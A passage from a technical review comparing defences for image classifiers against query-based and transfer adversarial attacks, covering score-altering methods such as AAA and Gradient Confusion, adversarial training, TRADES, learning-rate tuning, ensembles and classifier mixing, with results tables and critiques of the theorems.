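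Dashed Line makes the returned margin a discontinuous function of the true margin. When an attacker lowers the true margin from 4.6 to 4.5, the returned margin falls from 5.02 to 0.45. Every true margin between 0 and 4.5 then returns more than 0.45, so the search gets stuck. On the upper branch, a lower returned margin does mean progress, but the attacker can't tell which branch produced a given value.

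AAA is also designed to give customers an accurate confidence. It calculates a calibrated confidence using a temperature, as Zimmer and colleagues do, then adjusts the raw outputs in 100 small steps to bring both the margin and the top probability close to their targets. These targets can conflict. If the returned margin is 0.1, the top probability can't exceed 52%, even when the calibrated confidence is 99%. The result is then a compromise between misleading attackers and informing customers. The targets conflict less for pictures with a true margin above 6, because the returned margin is also at least 6 and the top probability is close to 100% either way.

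### Turning the apparent gradient

Gradient Confusion, from Javeri and colleagues, uses the network's weights to choose scores that should point the attacker in a wrong direction. For each query:

1. The defence runs the classifier and calculates how the margin and the raw outputs change with each colour value in the picture.
2. It looks for a new set of probabilities that would make the apparent gradient of the margin point as far as possible from the true one. The sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities should be at most 0.5.
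3. It rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 100%.
4. If a different label now comes first, it swaps that label's probability with the original top label's.

For ImageNet, the defence optimises only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities, to save time.

A simplified example shows how altered scores can change a gradient's direction. Suppose the true probabilities of three labels are 70%, 20% and 10%, so the second label is the easiest wrong label for the attacker to reach. If the service returns 50%, 10% and 40%, the third label looks closer and the attacker aims for it instead. If the three raw outputs respond to the picture equally strongly and in unrelated directions, the apparent gradient is about 51° from the true one. This method needs at least three labels, because with two, changing the probabilities can alter the length of the gradient in step 2 but not its direction.

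### What the theorems prove

Fu and colleagues prove two theorems about a random version of Dashed Line, in which each answer uses the upper branch with probability p. The first concerns an ordinary attacker with unlimited queries who accepts a new picture only if the returned margin falls. Suppose the true margin starts at w or more and no single step changes it by more than e. Then:

probability of success ≤ p^k, where k is (w − e)/e rounded down

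The attacker has to draw the upper branch at every step through the lowest band, because a single draw of the lower branch ends the search. With w = 6, e = 0.5 and p = 0.5, k is 11 and the probability of this is at most 0.05%. This is a guarantee against that attacker, but it depends heavily on step size. The limit rises to 25% with e = 2 and to 100% once e is above 3.

Square Attack beat the random version on 30% of pictures for one ImageNet network within 2,500 queries, so the assumptions must fail for many pictures. Some probably start with a margin below 6, and Square Attack's opening stripes change the whole picture, which could move the margin a long way in one step.

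The second theorem concerns an attacker who knows that the scores may be misleading and reverses direction whenever the search stalls. Under the same assumptions, the expected number of reversals is at least 2p(1 − p) × (w − 2e)/e, with the fraction rounded down. For the values above, this minimum is only 5. The attacker in the tests reverses after 23 failed attempts in a row, so the theorem guarantees an expected delay of roughly 115 queries.

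Javeri and colleagues also prove two theorems for a service that returns true scores with probability p and altered scores otherwise. The first gives an upper bound on the gradient of the true margin after a gradient-estimation attack. The bound is larger when the true and apparent gradients point in opposite directions, and they conclude from this that the defence provably slows the attack. Because it is only an upper bound, it has the same weakness as Qin and colleagues' bound for input noise, which Fu and colleagues also criticise. In addition, the defence as tested always returns altered scores, so p is zero and the bound involves dividing by zero.

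The second theorem is more useful because it gives a lower bound. It covers an attacker who takes a random Gaussian step and compares the margins before and after. If the true and apparent gradients are θ degrees apart and p is zero, the comparison has the wrong sign with probability at least:

θ/180 − a correction for curvature

For an angle of 50°, the first term is 28%. The correction grows with the step size and the number of colour values, so it can easily cancel the first term. For a CIFAR picture whose true and apparent margins both have a curvature equal to their slope, the guarantee at 50° disappears once the step size μ exceeds about 0.0001. The theorem also doesn't show how many queries a whole attack needs.

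The measured angles suggest that the defence diverts the attacker's search without reversing it. On ten ImageNet images they ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, with many near 50°. On ten CIFAR-10 images the average stayed around 25° to 28°, compared with 8° to 10° for AAA. All these angles are below 90°, so a small step down the apparent gradient still lowers the true margin. At 50°, the margin falls at 64% of the full rate. An angle of 26° would make only about 14% of comparisons wrong, which seems too few to explain how well the defence works on CIFAR-10. Sudden jumps in the returned scores from one query to the next may also contribute.

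### Results under ordinary attacks

Javeri and colleagues also tested most of these defences in their input-noise experiment, which used a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and 1,000 queries. The last four columns of the table give attack success rates, and every attack except BruSLeAttack has an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05.

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Square | SignHunter | Bandit | BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
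| None | – | 99% | 99% | 98% | 80% |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 1 point | 81% | 66% | 41% | 83% |
| Noise on raw outputs | 0.6 points | 64% | 39% | 48% | 69% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 47% | 21% | 25% | 52% |
| AAA, sine | 0.1 points | 43% | 32% | 38% | 67% |
| Gradient Confusion | 0 | 31% | 15% | 28% | 39% |

Every attack except Bandit succeeds least often against Gradient Confusion. Square Attack's success rate is lower against Gradient Confusion than against AAA, by much more than the sampling error of about three points. When Square Attack did succeed against Gradient Confusion, it took an average of 11 queries, compared with 112 on the undefended network. It therefore tends to succeed almost immediately or not at all, which fits a search that soon gets stuck.

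However, the ranking depends on the network and settings. On ImageNet with the transformer ViT-B/16, Square Attack succeeded on 34% of pictures with Gradient Confusion and 27% with AAA. The row for noise on raw outputs may not be a fair test of the defence that Aithal and Li proposed, because the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and Javeri and colleagues mention no confidence threshold.

Random Logit Scaling is also stronger with a wider range of multipliers. Dashtbani and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and found that raising the maximum multiplier from 10 to 1,000 cut Square Attack's success rate from 60% to 43% and Bandit's from 26% to under 2%. NES still succeeded on 73% of images with the wider range, perhaps because it averages many comparisons for each step.

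The table also omits the linear version of AAA, which is the stronger one against ordinary attacks. Fu and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the undefended networks labelled correctly, using Square Attack with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. These are robust accuracies:

| Network | No defence | Input noise, 0.02 | AAA, sine | AAA, linear | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
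| WideResNet-50 | 2% | 53% | 52% | 73% | 72% |
| RegNet-Y | 3% | 54% | 62% | 80% | 76% |
| MaxViT-T | 15% | 73% | 71% | 92% | 91% |

Dashed Line does slightly worse here than linear AAA, so the argument for using it depends on how it performs against attackers who adapt to the defence. The sine version of AAA is about 20 points behind the linear version on all three networks. Gradient Confusion beat the sine version by 13 points against Square Attack on CIFAR-10, so it might not have beaten the linear version.

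In the original AAA experiments, an ordinary attacker gained little from more queries. Chen and colleagues ran Square Attack on the whole CIFAR-10 test set with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.031, and measured robust accuracy over all the images. On the undefended network, it fell from 39% after 100 queries to 0.1% after 2,500. With linear AAA, it fell only from 81.4% to 80.6%, while clean accuracy stayed at 94.8%. Nearly all the successful attacks on the defended network therefore came within the first 100 queries.

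An attacker with a substitute model did considerably better. QueryNet trains several substitutes on the service's answers and uses them to choose its next queries. It reduced AAA's robust accuracy to 50% within 100 queries, though it too gained almost nothing from the next 2,400 queries. A looser distortion bound also helps the attacker. With an ℓ2 bound of 2.5, Square Attack reduced AAA's robust accuracy to 70% after 100 queries and 63% after 2,500.

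### Costs other than accuracy

A defence can leave every label unchanged and still make the scores less useful. One measure of this is calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Dashtbani and colleagues measured it on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Another is the total change in the probabilities, which can range from 0 to 2. Javeri and colleagues measured this change on 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

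| Defence | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | Average change in probabilities, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 0 |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 3.0% | 0.11 |
| Noise on raw outputs | 2.6% | 0.26 |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 4.0% | 0.33 |
| AAA, sine | 2.2% | 0.28 |
| Gradient Confusion | not measured | 0.58 |

A total change of 0.58 means the defence moves 29 percentage points of probability from some labels to others. This change is more than five times that caused by input noise. It also exceeds the method's limit of 0.5, and the largest change was 1.25. The defence probably exceeds the limit because it rescales the probabilities, and sometimes swaps two of them, after applying the limit.

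AAA has a lower calibration error than the undefended network, but a well-chosen temperature improves calibration without any defence, so a fairer comparison would be with a calibrated, undefended network. Calibration can also be good on average while errors on individual pictures are large. AAA changed the probabilities by 0.28 on average and by 1.60 at most.

With its wide range, Random Logit Scaling removes nearly all the information from the scores. When the scaling factor m can be anything up to 1,000, it is above 10 in 99% of answers. A label with an original probability of 60% against a single rival is then returned with more than 98%. The measured calibration error for this range is 4.5%, about what the network would have if it always reported 100% confidence, because it gets almost exactly that share of pictures wrong.

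Dashtbani and colleagues nevertheless found that the average change in probabilities on CIFAR-10 was small, and slightly lower than with input noise. Most CIFAR-10 pictures already get a confidence close to 100%, so scaling barely changes their scores. The distortion mostly affects uncertain pictures, for which customers have the most reason to look at the score.

Fu and colleagues don't report calibration error for Dashed Line, but they prove that it changes the margin by at most the width of a band. This bound still allows large changes in confidence. In the earlier example, a true margin of 4.5 was returned as 0.45, which lowers the confidence from 99% to 61%. The defender can keep the returned scores closer to the true ones by using the upper branch more often, because that branch changes the margin by at most 1.8 when w is 6. In tests with a looser distortion bound of 0.07, the defence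 stayed strong until the upper branch covered more than 90% of each band.

Most of these defences need very little extra computing. Random Logit Scaling takes one multiplication per label, and Dashed Line changes only the top score. With its usual 100 steps, AAA increased the time per CIFAR-10 image from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds. With 20 steps, it took 1.03 milliseconds, and robust accuracy after 100 queries was only two points lower. AAA also needs some labelled images to choose the temperature.

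Gradient Confusion is more demanding than the other score-changing defences, which need only the raw outputs. It needs the network's weights, so a company that resells access to somebody else's model couldn't use it. It also has to calculate gradients through the whole network for every query. Javeri and colleagues report that the method adds about 15% to the running time, which seems low because calculating the gradients normally takes at least as long as classifying the picture.

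### Who needs truthful scores

Dashtbani and colleagues give two examples of customers who rely on accurate scores. Medical users might act on a result only when its confidence is high. Other customers use the gap between the top two scores to detect inputs unlike the training data, because that gap is usually smaller for unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose a clinic asks a doctor to check every picture with a confidence below 90%. A picture with true probabilities of 80% and 20% should go to the doctor. With Random Logit Scaling between 0.5 and 10, the reported confidence is above 90% whenever m is above 1.58, so the picture skips the check 89% of the time. Dashed Line can cause the opposite mistake, where the doctor has to check a picture that the classifier was 99% sure about. Random Logit Scaling also gives the same picture a different confidence each time the clinic submits it.

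These distortions do not harm customers who need only the label, but the company could stop sending those customers scores, which protects at least as well as any defence that never changes a label. A score-changing defence is therefore worth using only if the altered scores are still useful to customers. This is hard to judge for Dashed Line and Gradient Confusion because their calibration figures are missing.

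## Experiments that alter training

Retraining the network can move the decision boundary away from ordinary pictures, leaving fewer adversarial examples within ε of them, whereas changing the returned scores removes none. Retraining for robustness usually lowers clean accuracy and is much slower than standard training.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss, −log(p), where p is the score of the correct label. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst allowed version of each picture instead:

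minimise the average, over training pictures, of [the largest loss(x′, y) with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε]

Finding the largest loss exactly is impractical for a deep network, so the defender approximates it by attacking their own network as it trains:

1. Add a tiny random change to each picture in a batch.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss and move every colour value a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
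3. Trim the total change to within ε, then repeat steps 2 and 3, typically ten times.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping their original labels.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that ten attack steps make each training update take nine times as much compute. The defender uses a white-box attack during training, so the method isn't designed around any particular query attack.

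This loss includes only the altered pictures, so it gives no direct control over clean accuracy. TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues based on their split of robust error into natural and boundary error, has a separate term for each goal:

loss(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × [the largest loss(f(x), f(x′)) with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original picture. The second measures how far the prediction for the altered picture can move from the prediction for the original. It doesn't involve the correct label, so the defender can also calculate it on unlabelled pictures. When 1/λ is zero, this is ordinary training. When 1/λ is very large, the network minimises the loss by giving every picture the same answer, which makes its predictions perfectly stable but useless for classification.

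Zhang and colleagues trained networks with different weights and tested them with white-box attacks. The ℓ∞ bound was 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST.

| Weight 1/λ | CIFAR-10: clean / robust | MNIST: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% / 26.5% | 99.4% / 91.1% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% / 41.5% | 99.4% / 93.2% |
| 1 | 87.0% / 44.7% | 99.3% / 94.8% |
| 2 | 85.2% / 48.2% | 99.3% / 95.5% |
| 5 | 81.7% / 50.6% | 99.2% / 95.7% |

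On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 gains about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, but raising it from 1 to 5 gains only about one. On MNIST, the loss of clean accuracy is negligible, probably because handwritten digits are easier to classify.

TRADES also improved on plain adversarial training. On a larger CIFAR-10 network with a weight of 1, it reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0%. With a weight of 6, robust accuracy was 56.6% against a 20-step attack and 56.4% against a 1,000-step attack, which suggests that the protection doesn't depend on the attacker stopping early.

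### Results under query attacks

The first large test of TRADES against label-only attackers was the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. Each defence returned only labels and faced the five best untargeted attacks on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The TRADES entry came first among about 2,000 submissions. The mean ℓ2 change needed to fool it was 11% larger than for the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues don't give the entry's clean accuracy, so we can infer little about the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

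Zimmer and colleagues report both clean and robust accuracy. They took an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, and attacked it with PopSkipJump and SurFree under the same conditions as their tests of noise and JPEG compression (20,000 queries and an ℓ2 bound of 3). They also tested three other defences that alter training. OAT lets the defender adjust the balance between the two accuracies after training, PNI adds noise to the network's weights, and RSE inserts noise layers inside the network. The clean accuracies of the defended models are approximate, to within one or two percentage points.

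| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PopSkipJump | Robust accuracy, SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 47% | 21% |
| Adversarial training | 91% | 83% | 76% |
| OAT, first setting | 91% | 67% | 47% |
| OAT, second setting | 88% | 77% | 82% |
| PNI | 84% | 98% | 97% |
| RSE | 91% | 20% | 19% |

Adversarial training raised robustness by 36 points against PopSkipJump and 55 against SurFree, and lowered clean accuracy by about four points. Always-on noise of 0.05 lowered clean accuracy by 13 points and reached only 71% robustness against PopSkipJump. Random cropping, the best selective defence in Zimmer and colleagues' comparison, reached 43% against PopSkipJump at 91% clean accuracy. Selective JPEG compression beat adversarial training against SurFree, by 84% to 76%, but that difference is within the margin of error for 100 pictures.

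The comparison may have a problem, because robust accuracies of 98% and 97% for PNI are very unlikely if Zimmer and colleagues used pictures that the undefended network gets right. On those pictures, PNI's clean accuracy of 84% would limit its robust accuracy to about 84/95, or 88%. They may instead have chosen pictures that each defended network gets right, in which case the 83% for adversarial training corresponds to about 76% of all test pictures.

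The attacks again seem too weak for the distortion bound. RobustBench uses an ℓ2 bound of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, one sixth of the bound here. According to *VanillaBench*, the most robust model on RobustBench's list labels only 87% of test pictures correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, mostly white-box but including Square Attack. With a bound six times as large, many more adversarial examples should exist than PopSkipJump found. The ranking of the defences is probably more reliable than the 83% figure.

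An attacker can also succeed more often with a good substitute model. Zhang and colleagues made adversarial examples on other CIFAR-10 networks and transferred them to a TRADES network with 88.6% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 87.6% when the substitute was an ordinary network, but 70.1% when it was itself adversarially trained.

### Changing the learning rate

Adversarial training is expensive, so Zimmer and Karame (2026), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, asked how much robustness a defender can get from the settings of ordinary training. The most important of these is the learning rate η, which controls how far the weights move at each update:

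new weights = old weights − η × v

Here v combines the latest gradient with earlier ones. The other settings are momentum (how much the earlier gradients count), weight decay (how strongly training shrinks the weights) and batch size (how many images are used to compute each gradient). The default learning rate for CIFAR-10 is 0.1.

The target networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. Both attacks perturbed 1,000 random test images within an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. The query attack was Square Attack with a budget of 500 queries. The transfer attack generated its adversarial examples on ten substitute networks with various architectures, all trained with default settings.

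| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, Square Attack | Robust accuracy, transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 13% | 48% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 20% | 31% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 22% | 1% |
| 0.08 | 95% | 29% | 0% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 26% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 26% | 0% |

As the rate rises from 0.0001 to 0.08, clean accuracy and robustness to query-based attacks both increase, so the two don't always conflict. The same pattern appears on ImageNet, where raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.1 increased clean accuracy from 47% to 69% and robust accuracy against Square Attack from 12% to 34%. However, robust accuracy against transfer attacks fell from 20% to 11%.

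But the default rate already gives nearly all the benefit, so this is hardly a new defence against query attacks. The three-point advantage of 0.08 over 0.1 is small enough to be chance. The query budget is also low, and the 29% here might disappear with a larger one. In the AAA tests, which used nearly the same ℓ∞ bound, Square Attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network almost every time within 2,500 queries.

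### The smoothness argument

Zimmer and Karame explain the results by the curvature of the loss. Training with a high learning rate tends to overshoot narrow valleys in the loss and settle in wide ones, where small changes to the weights have little effect. Earlier research links this flatness to smoothness in the input, meaning that the loss also curves gently as the picture changes. Zimmer and Karame checked the link on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and found that lower learning rates produced sharper curvature.

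They then use a bound on the size of the smallest successful change to a picture:

size of change ≥ c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³

Here, c is how much the loss has to rise for the attack to succeed, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and σ is the loss's largest curvature. If c is 1 and the gradient has length 10, the lower bound on the change needed is 0.1 with no curvature and 0.05 with a curvature of 25. At a curvature of 50, the bound is zero and gives no guarantee. If the gradient stays the same, less curvature gives a stronger guarantee.

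The bound concerns the distance to an adversarial example, not the number of queries needed to find one. A smooth loss could even help some attackers, since the error in a gradient estimate grows with curvature. The experiment can't isolate smoothness, because the learning rate also changes clean accuracy and much else about the network.

Results for a second architecture, MobileNetV2, fit the argument less well. In the extended version of the study, *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), Zimmer and Karame trained groups of five such networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy against Square Attack rose from 16% at a learning rate of 0.0002 to 42% at 0.02, then fell to 31% at 0.08. Clean accuracy kept rising between 0.02 and 0.08, from 84% to 90%, so in that range the defender has to choose between clean and robust accuracy.

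Smoothness has the opposite effect on transfer attacks, according to Zimmer and Karame. A transfer attack works best when the substitute's gradient points in the same direction as the target's. They measured this alignment as the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. With a substitute trained at the default learning rate, the median cosine was about 0.25 for targets trained at high learning rates and approached zero for targets trained at low ones.

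Their supporting proposition is weaker than this measurement. It gives an upper limit on the chance that an adversarial example transfers, and the target's part of that limit is:

average loss on ordinary data / [ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − σε²]

Here ℓ is the smallest loss for a wrong label, B is the largest gradient, and S is the largest gradient similarity. Lower similarity makes the denominator larger and the limit smaller, as the proposition requires, but sharper curvature σ has the opposite effect. The proposition is true only if the effect of lower similarity is larger, which the proof doesn't establish. The attacker could also train substitutes at a low learning rate, which might restore some of the lost similarity.

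### Ensembles and tuned settings

Zimmer and Karame also tested ensembles, which average the raw outputs of several networks. At the default learning rate, these were the results:

| Networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, Square Attack | Robust accuracy, transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95% | 26% | 0% |
| Seven, each trained on all the data | 96% | 40% | 0% |
| Three, each trained on a different third | 92% | 48% | 7% |
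| Seven, each trained on a different seventh | 86% | 41% | 63% |

Seven networks trained on all the data have higher clean accuracy than one and are more robust to query-based attacks, but they take more computing because the service has to train all seven and run them on every picture. Splitting the data among the networks gives much more protection against transfer attacks, probably because the networks differ more, but each network learns from fewer examples and clean accuracy falls.

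Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of training settings for each kind of ensemble to find ones that work against both attacks. They looked for high clean accuracy and a high score on whichever attack did more damage. The learning rate had more effect on query attacks than the other three training settings did, especially in ensembles trained on all the data. The table compares the chosen models with JPEG compression and adversarial training.

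| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, Square Attack | Robust accuracy, transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, default settings | 95% | 26% | 0% |
| One network, tuned | 87% | 30% | 51% |
| One network, JPEG compression | 85% | 30% | 35% |
| Three networks on unevenly split data, tuned | 90% | 47% | 51% |
| One network, adversarial training | 86% | 68% | 69% |

The tuned single network has eight points less clean accuracy than the default and is barely more robust to query-based attacks. It is better described as a defence against transfer attacks. Adversarial training has one point less clean accuracy than the tuned network but is 38 points more robust to Square Attack. The tuned ensemble is a more serious alternative to adversarial training, with four points more clean accuracy but 21 points less robustness to query-based attacks.

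Tuning takes much less computation than adversarial training. The tuned single network needed 41 passes through the training data, compared with an average of 186 for the default settings. Adversarial training can take up to 40 hours on a graphics processor for each model. A company that trains a model once and then serves millions of customers might still prefer adversarial training.

### The remaining gap in clean accuracy

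An adversarially trained model with 86% clean accuracy may have lost a little accuracy or a lot, depending on what the same architecture achieves with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models. The comparison is fairest for the robust models with an exact architecture match, which are about half of the total. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, so the robustness results are mostly white-box.

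| Images and bound | Models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average gap in clean accuracy, exact matches | Most robust model: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points | 93.6% / 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points | 95.5% / 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points | 75.1% / 44.8% |
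| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 78.8% / 62.1% |

Only two robust models have higher clean accuracy than their matched ordinary models, both by 0.4 points. Neither is good evidence that the accuracy gap can close completely, because one is matched with a model of a related architecture instead of the same one, and the other is on ImageNet, where many of the ordinary models were trained with an older recipe.

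The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has narrowed over time. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of newly published robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best ordinary model improved only from 87.5% to 91.0%. On CIFAR-10, the large TRADES network of 2019 had 84.9% clean and 56.4% robust accuracy. The most robust model of 2024 is about nine points higher in clean accuracy and 19 points higher in robust accuracy, tested with almost the same distortion bound and a generally stronger attack. Better methods can therefore improve both accuracies at once, even though each method still has its own trade-off. *VanillaBench* appeared in July 2026, but RobustBench's newest models date from 2024, so the current gap may be smaller.

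### More data and larger models

Much of this progress came with larger networks and artificial training pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million pictures produced by image generators. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which mixes performance on ordinary and attacked pictures:

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. More weights shrink the first part and more images shrink the second, but E remains no matter how large N and D become. Less realistic images raise E and change how much extra data helps.

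Guided by this formula, they trained a network on 300 million artificial pictures and reached 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, three points above the previous best. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, but reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. Scale alone is therefore an impractical way to close the gap, although better architectures and training methods could change the formula.

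Part of the limit comes from how researchers define robust accuracy. In a small study, people also gave the original label to only about 90% of the attacked pictures, because the attack had changed the rest so much that the label no longer fitted. As in the example with stripes, a classifier that recognises what such a picture now shows is counted as wrong. At CIFAR size, an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 is apparently not always small enough to preserve the correct label.

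Later evidence also points to diminishing returns from more training data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) studied networks whose outputs can't change faster than their inputs, which makes it possible to prove that no attack within a given distance succeeds. Each doubling of the training data improved this proven robust accuracy by less than the one before, particularly when the network stayed the same size. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) concludes from earlier work that adversarial training benefits most from high-quality artificial images. None of these results covers attackers with a limited number of queries.

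### Mixing two classifiers

Another approach is to keep an accurate network and a robust one, and combine their probabilities for each label:

mixed probability = (1 − α) × standard probability + α × robust probability

The robust network's weight, α, is at least one half. Suppose α is 0.8, the standard network gives 100% to dog, and the robust network gives 45% to cat and 35% to dog. The mixture gives 36% to cat and 48% to dog, so the standard network corrects the robust one. If the robust network instead gives 70% to cat and 20% to dog, the mixture gives 56% to cat and 36% to dog, and the robust network's answer stands.

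In general, the standard network can add at most 1 − α to a wrong label's probability. It therefore can't change the answer when the robust network's top label leads by more than (1 − α)/α, which is 25 points in this example. If the lead stays above that threshold under every allowed change to the picture, the mixture is robust too. Raw outputs are unbounded, so if they were mixed instead, a very confident standard network could override the robust one. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) found that mixing probabilities also worked better than mixing raw outputs in white-box tests.

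The method depends on the robust network being less confident when it is wrong. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in robust models with many architectures and training methods. Their version strengthens the pattern by reshaping the robust network's raw outputs so that narrow margins shrink and wide ones grow. The defender chooses only four numbers, including α, and doesn't retrain either network. An earlier method, from *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023), trains an additional network to control the mixing.

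On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points over its robust network, from about 75% to 83%, and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.9 points. Adaptive smoothing with the same two networks raised clean accuracy by 10.0 points and lowered robust accuracy by 4.0. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the robust networks had less accuracy to recover, MixedNUTS removed 29% and 12% of the clean errors and lost between 1% and 2% of the robust accuracy. These are among the best trade-offs in this literature, but the mixed classifier with the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 in *VanillaBench* is still 10.9 points behind the best ordinary model.

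Mixing also takes more computation, because the service has to run two networks on every picture. Bai and colleagues report an increase of at least 25% over the robust network alone. In their tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, a single TRADES network as large as the two mixed networks combined did no better than a smaller one, so size alone doesn't explain the benefit of mixing.

Bai and colleagues tested the mixture with an adapted version of AutoAttack and don't report results for query attacks alone. A white-box attacker can also send queries, so the mixture should be at least as robust to an attacker who can only send queries, given the same distortion bound. The gain in clean accuracy doesn't depend on the attack. But an ordinary network also withstands some attacks with small query budgets, so white-box results don't show how much more robust the mixture is than an undefended network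 against query attacks.

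## Experiments with larger budgets and informed attackers

Most of the experiments so far stop each attack after a fixed number of queries and use an attack that doesn't account for the defence. Both choices favour the defender, because a real attacker may have time for more queries and may know or guess how the defence works.

### Success as the budget grows

Dashtbani and colleagues measured attack success at four query budgets. They don't name the attack, but the figures are close to their other results for Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05.

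| Defence | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 76.1% | 79.1% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 65.4% | 67.9% | 68.5% | 73.6% |
| Noise in the features | 61.7% | 63.7% | 65.7% | 69.0% |
| Noise on raw outputs | 62.2% | 63.0% | 64.3% | 67.1% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 44.5% | 44.5% | 44.5% | 46.2% |
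| AAA, sine | 44.0% | 44.3% | 44.5% | 46.2% |

As the budget grows from 1,000 to 5,000 queries, the attack's success rate rises by nearly six percentage points against the lighter input noise but barely rises against AAA or the wider range of logit scaling. Dashtbani and colleagues conclude that their defence gives real robustness rather than merely delaying the attack. That seems right for this attack, but a different search method might still succeed.

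The rise in success rate between 5,000 and 10,000 queries may not be real. Unlike most of the earlier figures, those in the last column don't correspond to a whole number of images out of 1,000. If that column excludes the 4.5% of images that the network misclassifies even without an attack, 44.5% becomes 46.6% with no new successes. The average query counts also look inconsistent with one continuous run. Any success that needed the larger budget must have taken more than 5,000 queries, yet the averages for input noise of 0.01 imply that the additional successes took about 2,600 each.

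A larger query budget can matter far more in other settings. Against a defence that adds very light noise to inputs, the success rate of the label-only attack HopSkipJump rose from 48% at 2,000 queries to 82% at 10,000.

The distortion bound can also matter more than the number of queries. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled the bound from 0.05 to 0.1 at 10,000 queries, Square Attack's success rate against logit scaling between 0.5 and 10 rose from 60% to 94%. With the wider scaling range, it rose from 43% to 85%. The smaller bound is the more relevant test, because a bound of 0.1 allows changes of 25 steps on the 255-step colour scale, which people may well notice.

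### Comparing results from different budgets

The main studies of defences set very different maximum query budgets: 500 in the work on learning rates, 1,000 for Gradient Confusion, 2,500 for AAA and Dashed Line, and 20,000 for selective activation. Their robust accuracies can't be ranked together, because Square Attack reduced the accuracy of undefended CIFAR-10 networks to 26% after 500 queries and to almost zero after 2,500. A defence with 30% robust accuracy at 500 queries could therefore be much weaker than one with 20% at 2,500.

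Results at one query budget also cannot be reliably converted to another, because success grows at a different rate for each attack and defence. On undefended ImageNet networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that SimBA's success rate levelled off while those of Bandit and Square Attack kept rising. Among label-only attacks, *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget Regimes* (2020) reports that other attacks needed 50,000 to 100,000 queries or more to come close to what its Bayes attack achieved with 1,000. On CIFAR-10, though, one of them matched it with only five times as many queries. Zheng and colleagues allow targeted attacks 100,000 queries because most would not produce a single adversarial example within the 10,000 they allow for untargeted attacks.

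Even results with the same stated settings can disagree:

| Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, 1,000 queries | Input noise, 0.01 | Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dashtbani and colleagues, test of repeated answers | 57% | 40% |
| Dashtbani and colleagues, test of budgets | 76% | 51% |
| Javeri and colleagues | 81% | 47% |

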